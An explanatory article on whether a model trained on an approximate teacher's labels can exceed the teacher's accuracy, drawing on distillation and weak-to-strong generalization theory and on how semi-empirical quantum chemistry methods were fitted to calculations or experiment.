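# Can a model trained on an approximate teacher become more accurate than the teacher? Imitation compared with fitting to measured outcomes

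## Two things a model can be fitted to

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable parameters, and training adjusts them to bring the model's outputs as close as possible to a set of target values, or labels. Labels can come from measuring outcomes, such as by running an experiment, playing a game to its end or recording whether a customer got a refund. They can also come from a source that gives approximate answers, such as a simplified calculation, an existing AI model or a person giving a quick opinion.

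Measured labels usually cost more than approximate ones, so the practical choice is between many approximate labels and a few measured ones. Chemists have long faced this choice, since they can fit a fast method either to approximate quantum calculations or to laboratory data. It is also arising more often in AI. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes labelling data with one trained model and then training a more capable one on those labels as increasingly common.

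A model trained to reproduce approximate labels often reproduces their mistakes too. But sometimes a model trained only on an approximate source becomes more accurate than the source. Whether this happens depends on what kind of mistakes the source makes.

Approximate labels can replace slow manual annotation, as a case from robotics shows. A robot that works with people has to detect where they are looking, using a model small enough to run on board. Training such a model normally takes a large amount of video in which people have marked the gaze target frame by frame. In *Training Lightweight Gaze Models without Target Gaze Annotation*, Lewis and Fu (2026) instead trained two small models on the outputs of an existing specialist model, Gaze-LLE. Gaze-LLE takes about a second per frame on a laptop processor, 32 times as long as the smaller of the two models, so they ran it once, in advance,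 over about 361,000 training examples.

### The terms

The teacher is the source of the approximate labels, and the student is the model trained to reproduce them. A teacher can be a program, an AI model or a person. A measured outcome is a target that comes from the world or from a reliable check, such as an experimental reading, the result of a game, or a proof that a proof checker has accepted.

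The true value is the perfectly correct answer. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), in *true quantity value*, an entry in the international vocabulary of measurement, calls it "in practice, unknowable". Measured outcomes serve as a substitute, but they have errors too, so a comparison against them is informative only if those errors are small, or at least unrelated to the teacher's.

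A model's accuracy is how close its outputs are to the true values, which is also how JCGM defines accuracy for measurements. Its fidelity is how close its outputs are to the teacher's, whether or not the teacher is right.

In metrology, random error varies unpredictably when someone repeats a measurement, and JCGM notes that its average is generally assumed to be zero. Systematic error stays constant or varies predictably, and JCGM notes that a person who knows its size can correct for it. Repeating a question is a poor way to tell the two apart for many teachers, because a deterministic program gives the same wrong answer every time. The important distinction for a student is whether the error follows a pattern across different inputs. A teacher's systematic error is therefore the part that recurs on similar inputs, and a student can learn it as if it were part of the subject. Random error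 is the part that can't be predicted from the input and that averages to zero over many items.

The student's class is the set of functions that the student can represent. A large neural network has a far larger class than a straight-line fit.

### A teacher that reads 2 units too high

Suppose a teacher's estimates have a constant error of +2 units and a random error that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 3. The average squared error is 2² + 3² = 13, because the cross term between the two errors averages out. The root-mean-square error is the square root of that, √13, or about 3.6.

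A student trained on the teacher's labels to minimise squared error does best by predicting the average label for each kind of item, which is the true value plus 2. With nine labels for the same quantity, the random error shrinks from 3 to 3/√9 = 1, and the student's total error is √(4 + 1), about 2.2, compared with √(4 + 9), about 3.6, for the teacher. With nine hundred labels, the random error is 0.1 and the total error is about 2.0. The student is now much more accurate than the teacher, even though it was trained only on the teacher's labels. More labels won't bring its error below 2, because averaging doesn't remove an error that all the labels share.

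If a teacher's labels are on average 2 units too high, collecting more of them won't reveal the error, because an unbiased teacher would give the same labels if every true value were 2 units larger. To correct the error, someone has to compare a few of the labels with values from another source, find that the labels average 2 units higher, and subtract 2.

Measured outcomes are useful even when they are noisy, but a very small number of them can produce a less accurate model than the teacher's labels would. Suppose each outcome has the same random error of 3 and no offset. A single outcome gives an error of 3, which is worse than the student's error of 2. Three outcomes bearing on the same quantity give an error of 3/√3, about 1.7, which is better. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) reports the same kind of crossover in a simulated regression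 with five input variables, where the teacher's labels were less noisy than the outcomes but systematically off. With equal numbers of labels of each kind, the teacher's labels produced the better student up to 18 training examples, and outcomes did from 19 on.

Sudjianto and Burakov also ran the comparison on real credit card complaints to a US regulator, predicting whether the company would pay the customer. The teacher was a simple statistical model of the words in each complaint, fitted to older cases. They then trained two copies of a small language model on 64,000 newer complaints, one on the teacher's probabilities and the other on what the companies had done. They scored each model by the cost of its mistakes per 1,000 complaints, counting both missed payouts and needless reviews. The cost was 90.0 for the teacher, 89.6 for the student trained on its probabilities and 82.7 for the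 student trained on outcomes, about 8% below the teacher. The difference is in the direction the arithmetic predicts, but its size is less certain. Each student was trained only once, and on another measure, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, the gap between the two students was small enough to be chance.

The offset example assumes that the teacher's random error is independent from one label to the next, so that many labels average it out. A teacher that is itself a fitted model may not satisfy this. Errors it picked up from chance features of its own training data are fixed before it starts labelling, so they recur across labels, and a student can learn them like any other pattern. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse this for a linear teacher and a linear student of the same class. The student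 becomes more accurate than the teacher only when the number of teacher labels falls in an intermediate range. With too few labels it has too little to learn from, and with too many it inherits the teacher's noise.

Restricting the student's class can also make the student more accurate than its teacher, because a student cannot learn an error that it cannot represent. Suppose the true values are proportional to an input spread evenly on both sides of zero, the teacher's labels are all 2 too high, and the student can only fit straight lines through the origin. The excess in the labels left of zero lowers the fitted slope by as much as the excess on the right raises it, so the student recovers the true slope without the offset. If the student also had a constant term, it would learn the full offset.

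Equally accurate teachers can therefore produce students that differ widely in accuracy. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) construct two situations in which the teachers' average squared error is 5 and the student could reach 2 if it trained on true labels. In the first, most of the teachers' error lies outside the student's class, and the student's error is 3. In the second, most of it lies inside, and the student's error is 6, which is worse than the teachers'.

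### Three claims that sound alike

Reports of a successful student tend to run together three comparisons that need different evidence.

Showing that a student beats its teacher requires comparing their errors on the same measured outcomes. Showing that it matches the accuracy it would have reached on true labels requires a second training run, with the same student and inputs and only the labels changed. Showing that it beats some other method that is worse than the teacher is easiest, but this is no evidence for either of the other claims.

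In the offset example, the student is more accurate than its teacher, with an error of 2 compared with 3.6. A student trained on plenty of true labels would be more accurate still, with an error close to zero.

The gaze experiment has a different pattern. Lewis and Fu scored everything against human annotation, as the average distance between the predicted and the marked point on an image whose sides have length 1. These are the results for the larger of their two students, with 21.9 million parameters, and the things one might compare it with:

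| Source of the prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Gaze-LLE, the teacher | 0.114 |
| Student trained on Gaze-LLE's labels | 0.187 |
| Same student trained on human annotation | 0.196 |
| Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, asked directly | 0.247 |
| Always guessing the centre of the image | 0.294 |

This student was much less accurate than its teacher. It did slightly better than the student trained on human annotation, but part of that lead seems to reflect missing information. The student could see a crop of the person's head but wasn't directly told where the head was in the frame. When Lewis and Fu supplied the position, the errors became 0.183 and 0.186, a difference within the noise, so it is safer to say the two students matched. The student also clearly beat Qwen3-VL, an 8-billion-parameter model several hundred times its size, but reporting only that result would mislead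 readers about how the student compares with its teacher.

Li and Cai prove a related point outside gaze, for linear students that learn from a weighted mixture of several teachers. They show that beating the mixture, beating the best single teacher and matching a student trained on true labels do not imply one another. In their first situation above, the student's error of 3 is better than the teachers' 5 but worse than the 2 it could have reached.

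### Why agreement with the teacher is no test of accuracy

All of these comparisons need measured outcomes in the test set. If the teacher labels the test data too, the resulting score measures the model's fidelity to the teacher, which on its own gives no information about accuracy.

In the offset example, the student predicts the true value plus 2, and the teacher's test labels are the true value plus 2 plus random error. The two differ only by the random error, so the student's measured error is 3. A perfect model, which always gives the true value, has a measured error of 3.6 on the same test, so it ranks below a student that is wrong on every item. If the teacher read 200 too high instead of 2, a new student trained on its labels would also have a measured error of 3.

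Lewis and Fu observed the same thing with real models. One of their deliberately bad teachers ignored gaze and returned the position of another person's face. Another was a vision-language model that located gaze targets less accurately than a guess at the image centre. When tested on held-out examples labelled by its own teacher, the smaller student of each had an error of 0.174 and 0.172 respectively, compared with 0.210 for the student trained on human annotation. Against the human annotation, their errors were 0.303 and 0.325, because they had learned to reproduce inaccurate teachers.

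A student can agree with its teacher on most items without having learned from it. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measure fidelity in classification as the share of test items on which teacher and student give the same top answer. They point out that two models trained separately, one 75% accurate and the other 95%, must agree on at least 70% of items, because both are right on at least that many.

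Higher fidelity to the teacher also does not reliably make the student more accurate. When Stanton and colleagues trained an image classifier on the outputs of another network of identical design, the student was at first more accurate than its teacher. Training on more images brought its answers closer to the teacher's and lowered its accuracy. This was to be expected, because a student that copies its teacher perfectly has exactly its teacher's accuracy. When the teacher was a stronger ensemble of three networks, extra images raised both fidelity and accuracy, though accuracy rose only slightly. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between how closely students agreed with their teachers and how well they performed.

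Fidelity can be used to bound a student's error once someone has measured the teacher's error against outcomes. According to Sudjianto and Burakov, the root-mean-square errors of teacher and student can differ by no more than the root-mean-square gap between their predictions. If that gap is 0.1, the student's error is within 0.1 of the teacher's.

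## Approximate quantum chemistry fitted to calculations or to experiment

Chemists have fitted fast methods to both calculations and experiments since the 1960s, and their results show how each choice affects accuracy. They most often need a molecule's energy, because differences in energy determine which molecules are stable and how readily they react. That energy follows from the Schrödinger equation, which governs the molecule's electrons. Nobody can solve the equation exactly except for very small systems, so every practical method is approximate.

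An ab initio calculation starts from the Schrödinger equation and the positions of the nuclei, and fits nothing to data on molecules. The simplest common version, Hartree-Fock, treats each electron as if it felt only the average influence of the others. Real electrons also avoid one another from moment to moment, which lowers the energy. Hartree-Fock omits this effect, called electron correlation. According to the University of Iceland course notes *Semi-empirical Approximations* (2025), Hartree-Fock reproduces the shapes of molecules quite well but gives poor bond energies. Ab initio methods that need more computation, such as coupled cluster, add correlation in stages.

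Density functional theory (DFT) calculates the energy from the density of the electrons in space. It would be exact if the formula relating density to energy were known, but it isn't, so chemists use approximate formulas, called functionals, such as PBE and B3LYP. Thiel (2014), in *Semiempirical quantum-chemical methods*, describes DFT as the field's main method because it is fairly accurate for the computing time it takes, but adds that there is no systematic way to improve it.

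### Leaving out most of the repulsion

A Hartree-Fock program builds a molecule's orbitals from simple functions centred on the atoms, called basis functions. A minimal basis contains the fewest functions needed. Most of the computation goes into calculating the repulsion between electrons. The product of two basis functions describes a cloud of charge, and an electron-repulsion integral is the repulsion between two of these clouds. Each integral therefore involves four basis functions, so doubling the number of functions multiplies the number of integrals by sixteen.

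Semi-empirical methods leave out most of these integrals. In NDDO (neglect of diatomic differential overlap), a cloud counts only if both of its functions belong to the same atom, so doubling the number of functions makes the list only four times as long. Two cruder approximations, INDO and CNDO, also ignore the shape of a cloud when calculating its effect on another atom. Husch, Vaucher and Reiher (2018), in *Semiempirical Molecular Orbital Models based on the Neglect of Diatomic Differential Overlap*, estimate that current NDDO methods are about a thousand times as fast as Hartree-Fock or DFT. The approximation is reasonable for a single integral, but Moussa (2025), in *The Enduring Relevance of Semiempirical Quantum Mechanics*, points out that large errors can accumulate over so many integrals.

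To compensate, developers replace some of the remaining terms with adjustable formulas and add an adjustable repulsion between atoms. They then fit the parameters by minimising the squared differences between the method's results and reference data. This is the same kind of training as in the offset example, with a student limited to a narrow class of functions. According to Thiel, an early NDDO method called MNDO has 5 to 7 optimised parameters per element, and its successor PM3 typically has 18.

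### Pople's target and Dewar's

John Pople, who introduced the CNDO, INDO and NDDO approximations in 1965, used Hartree-Fock as the teacher. He and his co-workers chose the parameters of CNDO/2 and INDO to reproduce Hartree-Fock results in a minimal basis. Thiel judges that such methods "can at best reach the accuracy of the target", which chemists now know to be rather poor. He does not prove this limit, but it is plausible because Hartree-Fock omits correlation in every molecule, so much of its error is systematic.

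Michael Dewar wanted realistic energies for organic molecules, so he fitted his parameters to experiment instead. This produced MINDO/3 in 1975, MNDO in 1977 and AM1 in 1985. James Stewart extended the series with PM3 in 1989, PM6 in 2007 and PM7 in 2012. Both fitted mainly to heats of formation (the heat taken up or given off when a compound forms from its elements), but also to molecular geometries, dipole moments (a measure of how unevenly charge is spread) and ionisation energies (the energy needed to remove an electron).

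Dewar's and Stewart's methods are still simplified Hartree-Fock calculations, and MINDO/3 uses Pople's INDO approximation. Their equations therefore leave out electron correlation, as Pople's do, so any improvement on Hartree-Fock has to come from the parameters.

### Errors against experiment

Stewart's PM7 paper, *Optimization of parameters for semiempirical methods VI* (2012), reports errors in the heats of formation of 1,366 simple organic compounds. The average error was 4.0 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol) for PM7, 4.4 for PM6, 5.1 for DFT with the B3LYP functional and 7.3 for Hartree-Fock. For scale, breaking the carbon-carbon bond in ethane takes about 90 kcal/mol.

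This comparison did not include CNDO/2 or INDO, but a method that copied Hartree-Fock perfectly would have the same error as Hartree-Fock. Stewart's Hartree-Fock calculations also used a larger basis than the minimal one that Pople's methods imitate. Data helped reduce the Hartree-Fock error too, because Stewart used fitted corrections for each kind of atom to convert the energies to heats of formation. PM7's error was still little more than half that of Hartree-Fock. Some of this advantage may come from Stewart having fitted PM7 to the same kind of data used in the comparison.

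Thiel collected benchmarks that include SCC-DFTB, a tight-binding method that is still widely used. It is a drastically simplified version of DFT, and most of its parameters come from DFT calculations. OM2, which Thiel's own group developed, is an NDDO method fitted to experiment, like AM1, but with better equations for the repulsion between electrons of neighbouring atoms. The figures are average errors in kcal/mol. G2 and G3 are sets of heats of formation, and GMTKN24 is a broader collection of reaction energies, reaction barriers and weak attractions between molecules.

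| Method | Source of its parameters | G2 | G3 | GMTKN24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM1 | Experiment | 7.37 | 6.27 | 14.52 |
| OM2 | Experiment | 3.36 | 3.15 | 8.33 |
| SCC-DFTB | Mostly DFT calculations | 9.19 | 4.50 | 13.87 |
| B3LYP | Full DFT calculation, for comparison | 2.35 | 7.12 | 4.82 |

Whether a method is fitted to calculations or to experiment does not alone determine how accurate it is relative to other methods. AM1 was more accurate than SCC-DFTB on G2 but less accurate on G3. OM2 had about half of AM1's error on both sets with the same kind of reference data, so better equations mattered at least as much as the data. All three fast methods, including SCC-DFTB, were more accurate than B3LYP on G3, which is a reason not to generalize Thiel's remark about CNDO/2 to every method built on calculations.

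The methods fitted to experiment compared less favorably with full DFT on GMTKN24, where B3LYP was much more accurate than all three fast methods. AM1 and OM2 compared best with full DFT on heats of formation, the property their developers had fitted.

### What the parameters absorb

A method can reproduce measured values only if its parameters compensate for what its equations omit. In MNDO and related methods, the repulsion between electrons on different atoms is weaker at short and medium distances than the exact integrals would give. Thiel interprets this as an average correction for correlation, because electrons that avoid each other repel each other less.

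A heat of formation measured at room temperature includes the energy of the electrons and stationary nuclei, the zero-point energy (the vibrational energy a molecule keeps even at absolute zero) and the energy of thermal motion. MNDO calculates only the first of these and treats it as the heat of formation. Fitting the parameters to measured heats of formation therefore adds vibrational and thermal contributions to a nominally electronic energy. A chemist who then adds a zero-point correction, as is normal with an ab initio energy, counts the zero-point energy twice.

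Husch and colleagues call this very unsatisfactory from a theoretical point of view. They also describe how Hicks and Thiel tested its effect by refitting MNDO to purely electronic energies. The errors on 36 medium-sized hydrocarbons were about as large as before, so the mixing seemed to do little harm. Later work traced poor results for very small and very large molecules to the same mixing. Medium-sized molecules dominate the reference data, and the parameters had absorbed an amount of vibrational energy that suits molecules of that size. Unlike the offset of 2 in the earlier example, which could be subtracted from every label, the correction here depends on the molecule, and a few parameters per element can only approximate it.

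No fit, even to measured outcomes, can correct an error that every function in the student's class has. Husch and colleagues considered eight hydrogen atoms at the corners of a very large cube and varied the number of electrons. The slope of the exact energy changes abruptly whenever the number of electrons per atom passes a whole number. MNDO, AM1 and PM6 miss these changes, as Hartree-Fock and approximate DFT do, and no choice of parameters would produce them.

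### Where the cancellation breaks down

A fitted method of this kind gets good answers because its adjusted terms offset the error in the energy caused by omitting integrals. Husch and colleagues note that the right adjustment depends, strictly speaking, on the arrangement of the nuclei, so the errors cancel reliably only for molecules that resemble those in the fit.

The errors can be large for complexes of transition metals such as platinum and palladium. In ten reactions in which a large complex loses one of the molecules attached to the metal, PM6 differed from high-level coupled-cluster energies by 31 kcal/mol on average, and PM7 by 27. One of these reactions should require about 50 kcal/mol, but PM6 predicted that it would release about 139. *Accuracy of PM6*, part of the manual for MOPAC, the program most users run these methods in, lists other severe faults. For example, PM6 makes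 the repulsion between two sodium ions too weak, so they bind to each other, and it has an error of 54 kcal/mol for a bare hydrogen ion.

Users get little warning of such failures. *The PPP model* (2025), a paper on one of the oldest semi-empirical methods, makes the general point that nobody can be sure how well parameters transfer to a new system without reference data for it. Developers can regain accuracy by refitting a method to one reaction or one family of compounds, but users then have to decide whether each new molecule is similar enough to those used in the fit.

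A small data set leaves the parameters uncertain. Husch and colleagues refitted three of MNDO's parameters, one for hydrogen and two for carbon, to the measured heats of formation of 12 hydrocarbons. They repeated the fit 1,000 times, each time drawing 12 values at random from the set with repeats allowed. The hydrogen parameter hardly changed, but one of the carbon parameters ranged from −0.87 to −0.33 in atomic units. For every molecule in the set, the resulting 95% interval for the heat of formation was more than 20 kJ/mol (about 5 kcal/mol) wide.

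### Calculations in place of missing experiments

Hydrocarbons are among the best-measured compounds in chemistry, but far less data exists for most of the periodic table. The reference data grew from fewer than 100 values for MNDO to about 800 for PM3 and more than 9,000 for PM6, but the need for data grew too. PM6 covers 70 elements, which gives 2,485 possible pairs, counting each element paired with itself, and its repulsion formula has two parameters per pair. Stewart concedes that the data left the vast majority of these pairs undefined. For some elements he had to make up constraints. To keep silver's parameters within reasonable bounds, he included the energy of a hypothetical state of the Ag³⁺ ion, a value with no chemical significance.

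Developers in Dewar's tradition have therefore long accepted accurate calculations where they lacked reliable measurements, as with the weak attractions between molecules, which are hard to measure well. The S22 database gives coupled-cluster energies for 22 pairs of small molecules. Corrections designed for these attractions cut PM6's average error on S22 from 3.17 to 0.36 kcal/mol. Stewart put all of S22 into PM7's training data and tested the method on a second calculated set, S66. For a variant of PM7 that predicts reaction barriers, he took every barrier height from high-level calculations. So although PM7 belongs to the experimental tradition, it was trained partly on calculations.

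Some of the calculations in PM7's training data were probably bad. On the full set of 4,369 compounds, which covers all the elements, PM7's average error in heats of formation was 12.0 kcal/mol, compared with 8.4 for the older PM6. Stewart had not expected this and looked for the cause. The unusually large errors were concentrated where reference data were scarce. Removing the terms he had added to get crystalline solids right reduced these errors but made the predictions for solids much worse. He concluded that many of the reference values for isolated molecules contradicted the measured properties of solids, and that the DFT calculations behind some of those values, especially for very heavy elements, were probably unsuitable.

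He kept the suspect values anyway, because deleting whatever PM7 failed to reproduce would have left no way to judge the method's accuracy. The 12.0 figure may therefore exaggerate PM7's true error, since part of it is disagreement with wrong labels. Only measurements on solids exposed the problem.

### A better teacher

Much recent work returns to Pople's strategy with a far more accurate target. *g-xTB* (2025) describes a tight-binding method for elements 1 to 103 that aims to match the DFT functional ωB97M-V. Its training molecules include "mindless molecules", which are random combinations of atoms, so the fit depends less on familiar compounds.

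Developers often compare such methods on GMTKN55, which succeeds GMTKN24 and contains 55 sets of energy differences. g-xTB scores 9.3 kcal/mol and ωB97M-V itself scores between 3 and 4, where lower is better. The score is an average of absolute errors that gives more weight to sets with small energy differences, so 9.3 is not the error to expect in a typical reaction energy. That score is for the first version of g-xTB. Grimme Lab's *g-xTB*, the program's download page, mentions substantial improvements since.

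Most of GMTKN55's reference values are high-level ab initio calculations, so the test compares g-xTB mainly with a better teacher and only indirectly with experiment. This matters little for a method with a score of 9.3, because the errors in the reference values are far smaller, but it would matter for a method almost as accurate as the references.

The errors of a student and its teacher can't differ by more than the gap between the two models, so the two scores also imply that g-xTB differs from its target, ωB97M-V, by more than 5 kcal/mol on average, weighted in the same way. Pople's ceiling still exists in this case, but g-xTB is far below it and could more than halve its error, without any new measurements, by reproducing ωB97M-V perfectly.

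The case for fitting to experiment has changed since Dewar chose it. His alternative was to fit to minimal-basis Hartree-Fock calculations, which have large errors in exactly the energies he wanted. Moussa attributes the choice to what was available at the time, which was an efficient level of theory and experimental heats of formation to use as reference data. A modern functional or a coupled-cluster calculation has much smaller systematic errors, and for many purposes they are smaller than the errors introduced when a fast method is fitted to it.

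Calculated labels are also much easier to get. *Using molecular similarity to construct accurate semiempirical electron structure theories* reports that ab initio calculations on small molecules can provide orders of magnitude more fitting data than experiments readily do. Calculations can cover distorted molecules, unstable ones and rare elements, and they can give the electronic energy without vibrational energy included. They can also supply the separate quantities that a heat of formation combines into one number. The fit in *Embedding parameters in ab initio theory to develop well-controlled approximations* (2013) used the separate energy contributions from every term in the electronic equations, so that errors in different terms could not easily cancel unnoticed.

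The same view now appears in the manual of MOPAC, the program built around Dewar's and Stewart's methods. The manual's *Notes on the Accuracy of PM7 and PM6-D3H4* state that further improvement in semi-empirical methods "will have to depend on reference data generated using high level methods".

Moussa observes another advantage of the experimental heats of formation used to fit PM6 and PM7, which is that they sample the molecules experimenters care about. It is less clear how the large calculated sets relate to what people use the methods for. He also notes that a semi-empirical method's accuracy depends on how similar the test cases are to its training data. For example, the GFN methods, g-xTB's predecessors, predict the energies of a molecule's different folded shapes better than PM6 and PM7 do, which he attributes to more direct training on the attractions involved.

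Even a good teacher can limit a student's accuracy once the student closely matches it. *A new parametrizable model of molecular electronic structure* (2011) presents a method fitted to coupled-cluster calculations with a modest basis set. A reviewer objected that the method's accuracy "will be limited by" those reference data.

A more accurate teacher does not always produce a more accurate student. In *When do machine-learned exchange-correlation improvements inherit into density-functional tight binding*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) built tight-binding methods that differed only in the functional used. One functional was PBE, and the other was a machine-learned functional that gives better band gaps (the energy needed to free an electron in a semiconductor). In full DFT calculations on diamond, silicon, silicon carbide and boron phosphide, switching to the machine-learned functional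 raised the gap by 2.1 to 3.6 electronvolts, towards the experimental values. In the tight-binding versions, the same switch lowered the gap by 1.9 to 3.9 electronvolts.

The tight-binding method can use only a potential that depends on position, whereas the machine-learned functional's effect on an electron also depends on the electron's orbital. Polat and colleagues prove that such a method cannot represent the functional exactly, although the proof alone does not explain why the gap moved the wrong way. Some other properties, such as the short-range repulsion between atoms in ionic solids, did follow the change of functional. Polat and colleagues recommend testing a new functional on a few solids to measure how much of its improvement carries over before fitting a whole method to it.

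## Which of the teacher's errors the student learns

A student does not always inherit all of its teacher's error. In the offset example, the line through the origin did not, because it could not represent a constant error. It is an exception to the rule implied by Thiel's judgment that a method fitted to Hartree-Fock can at best be as accurate as Hartree-Fock. For any student that finds the best fit in a linear class, a short calculation gives exactly how much error it inherits and when it is more accurate than its teacher.

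A class of functions is linear if adding two of its functions, or multiplying one by a number, always gives another function in the class. Straight-line fits form a linear class. So do the functions a neural network can produce when only its last layer is trained, which is a common way to adapt a pretrained model to a new task.

### Splitting the teacher's error

Let f be the true function and f + e the teacher, so e is the teacher's error on each input. The student is trained on unlimited labels, so any random error averages out. The trained student is the function in its class with the smallest mean squared difference from the teacher.

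For any function h, let Ph be the best fit to h within the class, Qh = h − Ph the residual, and ‖h‖² the average of h² over the inputs. Qh is uncorrelated with every function in the class, meaning that their product averages to zero. If it were correlated with one of them, adding a small multiple of that function to Ph would improve the fit.

The best fit to a sum is the sum of the best fits, so a student trained on f + e learns Pf + Pe. Its error is Pf + Pe − f, which equals Pe − Qf. Since Pe belongs to the class, it is uncorrelated with Qf, and the cross term vanishes from the average square:

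student's mean squared error = A + ‖Pe‖², where A = ‖Qf‖²

A is the error the student would have if it trained on true labels, because it would then learn Pf. The teacher's error splits in the same way, into ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖². Subtracting the student's error from the teacher's gives the student's gain:

gain = ‖Qe‖² − A

The student learns only the part of the teacher's error that it can represent. It also misses any part of the truth that it cannot represent, which adds A to its error. The student is more accurate than the teacher if the part of the teacher's error that it doesn't learn is larger than A. Li and Cai prove these formulas for weighted mixtures of teachers, of which a single teacher is the simplest case.

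### A teacher with two mistakes

Suppose two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each have mean 0 and variance 1. The true value is x₁, and the teacher's label is x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.4x₁x₂. The error terms, 0.3x₂ and 0.4x₁x₂, are uncorrelated because x₁ has mean 0 and is independent of x₂, so the teacher's mean squared error is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25.

A student that fits a constant plus multiples of x₁ and x₂ learns the teacher's 0.3x₂ term because it can represent that term. The product x₁x₂ is uncorrelated with every function this student can represent, so the best fit leaves it out. The student learns x₁ + 0.3x₂, with an error of 0.09, about a third of the teacher's. A student that also has a term for the product learns the teacher's function exactly, so its error is 0.25, the same as the teacher's. The extra term would have done no harm if the student had trained on true labels.

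A much less accurate teacher can be better for the linear student. Labels of x₁ + 0.9x₁x₂ have an error of 0.81, but a linear student trained on them learns x₁ with no error. Weighting several teachers by their own accuracy can therefore be a bad choice, and Li and Cai prove that the error it adds to A can be arbitrarily many times what the best weighting would add.

The input distribution, as well as the student's model class, determines which of the teacher's errors the student drops. If x₁ averages 1 instead of 0, with the same variance, the product x₁x₂ becomes correlated with x₂, and the linear student learns x₁ + 0.7x₂. Its error on those inputs is 0.49, compared with the teacher's 0.65. If someone later uses this student on inputs where x₁ averages 0, its error is still 0.49, nearly twice the teacher's 0.25.

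### When part of the truth is lost as well

In this example, the linear student could represent the truth, so A was zero and every teacher error it did not learn was a gain in accuracy. Now suppose the truth also contains some multiple of x₁x₂. The linear student still learns x₁ + 0.3x₂, because its labels are still x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.4x₁x₂.

| True value | Teacher's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
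| x₁ | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| x₁ + 0.1x₁x₂ | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| x₁ + 0.2x₁x₂ | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |
| x₁ + 0.4x₁x₂ | 0.09 | 0.25 | −0.16 |

When the truth is x₁ + 0.4x₁x₂, the teacher's product term is correct, and the student loses accuracy by leaving it out. The labels, the inputs and the student are the same in all four cases, so nobody could tell the cases apart without measured outcomes.

The sizes of the teacher's error and of A also don't determine whether the student improves on the teacher. Both were the same in Li and Cai's two situations, but one student became more accurate than its teacher and the other became less accurate.

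### Gain and misfit

In every row of the table, the student differs from its teacher by 0.4x₁x₂, a mean squared difference of 0.16. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) calls this mean squared difference the misfit. It proves that if the truth lies in the student's class, the student's mean squared error is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit.

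Their theorem covers convex classes, in which any weighted average of two functions in the class is also in the class. All linear classes are convex. The proof treats functions as points, with the mean squared difference between two functions as the squared distance between them:

1. The student is the point in the class closest to the teacher.
2. The truth is also in the class, and so, by convexity, is every point on the straight line from the student to the truth.
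3. None of those points is closer to the teacher than the student is, so the angle at the student between the truth and the teacher is at least 90 degrees.
4. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances. The teacher's error is therefore at least the student's error plus the misfit.

For a linear class, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the misfit. In other convex classes, the gain can be larger than the misfit. For example, a developer might know that a slope lies between 0 and 1 and limit the student to that range. If the true slope is 0.8 and the teacher's is 1.5, the student learns a slope of 1. With an input of mean 0 and variance 1, the teacher's error is 0.49 and the student's is 0.04, so the gain is 0.45, while the misfit is 0.25.

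Charikar and colleagues tested the relation on synthetic data and on three sets of molecular data, covering properties such as solubility. For the molecules, the student was a large pretrained model with an adjustable last layer, and the teachers were much smaller models. The gain closely followed the misfit. For lipophilicity, subtracting the misfit from each teacher's error predicted student errors of 0.90 to 1.20. The actual errors were 0.04 to 0.17 higher, which is the direction to expect if the student's class did not quite contain the truth. The student with the lowest predicted error also had the lowest actual error. However, making such predictions requires measured outcomes to find the teachers' errors.

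Even a small A can make the gain differ substantially from the misfit. For a linear class, the difference can be as large as 2√(A × misfit). When the truth in the table is x₁ + 0.1x₁x₂, A is only 0.01, but the gain is half the misfit.

The misfit measures only how much the student disagrees with its teacher, so the student can lose that much accuracy as well as gain it. Charikar and colleagues showed this by swapping the models in their synthetic experiment, so that an eight-layer network taught a two-layer one. The student became less accurate than its teacher by about the size of the misfit. The same happened with the original teacher and student when they cut the pretraining data from 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each to 5 tasks with 250 each, because the eight-layer student had then learned a poorer representation of the data than its two-layer teacher.

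Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy instead of squared error. Cross-entropy depends on the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem to this case, again for convex classes that contain the truth. The misfit becomes a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and depends on their order.

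The extension does not cover the usual way to train a classifier on a teacher's labels. The theorem requires weighting disagreements by the student's probabilities, but ordinary training weights them by the teacher's. The theorem also requires a convex class of models, which ordinary classifiers don't form, since the average of two logistic curves is not a logistic curve. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of many classifiers, for example 100, and prove a bound with an error term that shrinks as the number of classifiers grows. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives a related bound that does not need convexity.

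### Stopping before the student has learned everything

A large student network can represent almost any error its teacher makes, and if it trains for long enough on enough labels, it learns almost all of them. But it learns some parts of a function sooner than others, so a developer can stop training before the student learns the teacher's errors.

Suppose the flexible student from the example starts at zero and trains by gradient descent in small steps. By time t it has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−rt) of each term in the teacher's function, where r is the rate for that term. If the rate is 1 for x₁ and x₂ but 0.05 for their product, the student for a while behaves almost as if its class did not contain the product. At time 3 its error is 0.087, slightly below the linear student's 0.09. The error rises to 0.15 by time 20 and ends at the teacher's 0.25.

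Stopping early helps only if the student learns the truth faster than it learns the teacher's errors. If the product were part of the truth, a student stopped at time 3 would miss something correct, as the linear student did in the last row of the table.

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, proved that this effect does not require a sophisticated student. They studied random feature networks, which have two layers: a random first layer that stays fixed and an output layer whose weights are trained. Teacher and student differ only in width, the number of neurons. A sufficiently wide student can be much more accurate than its teacher if its training is stopped early.

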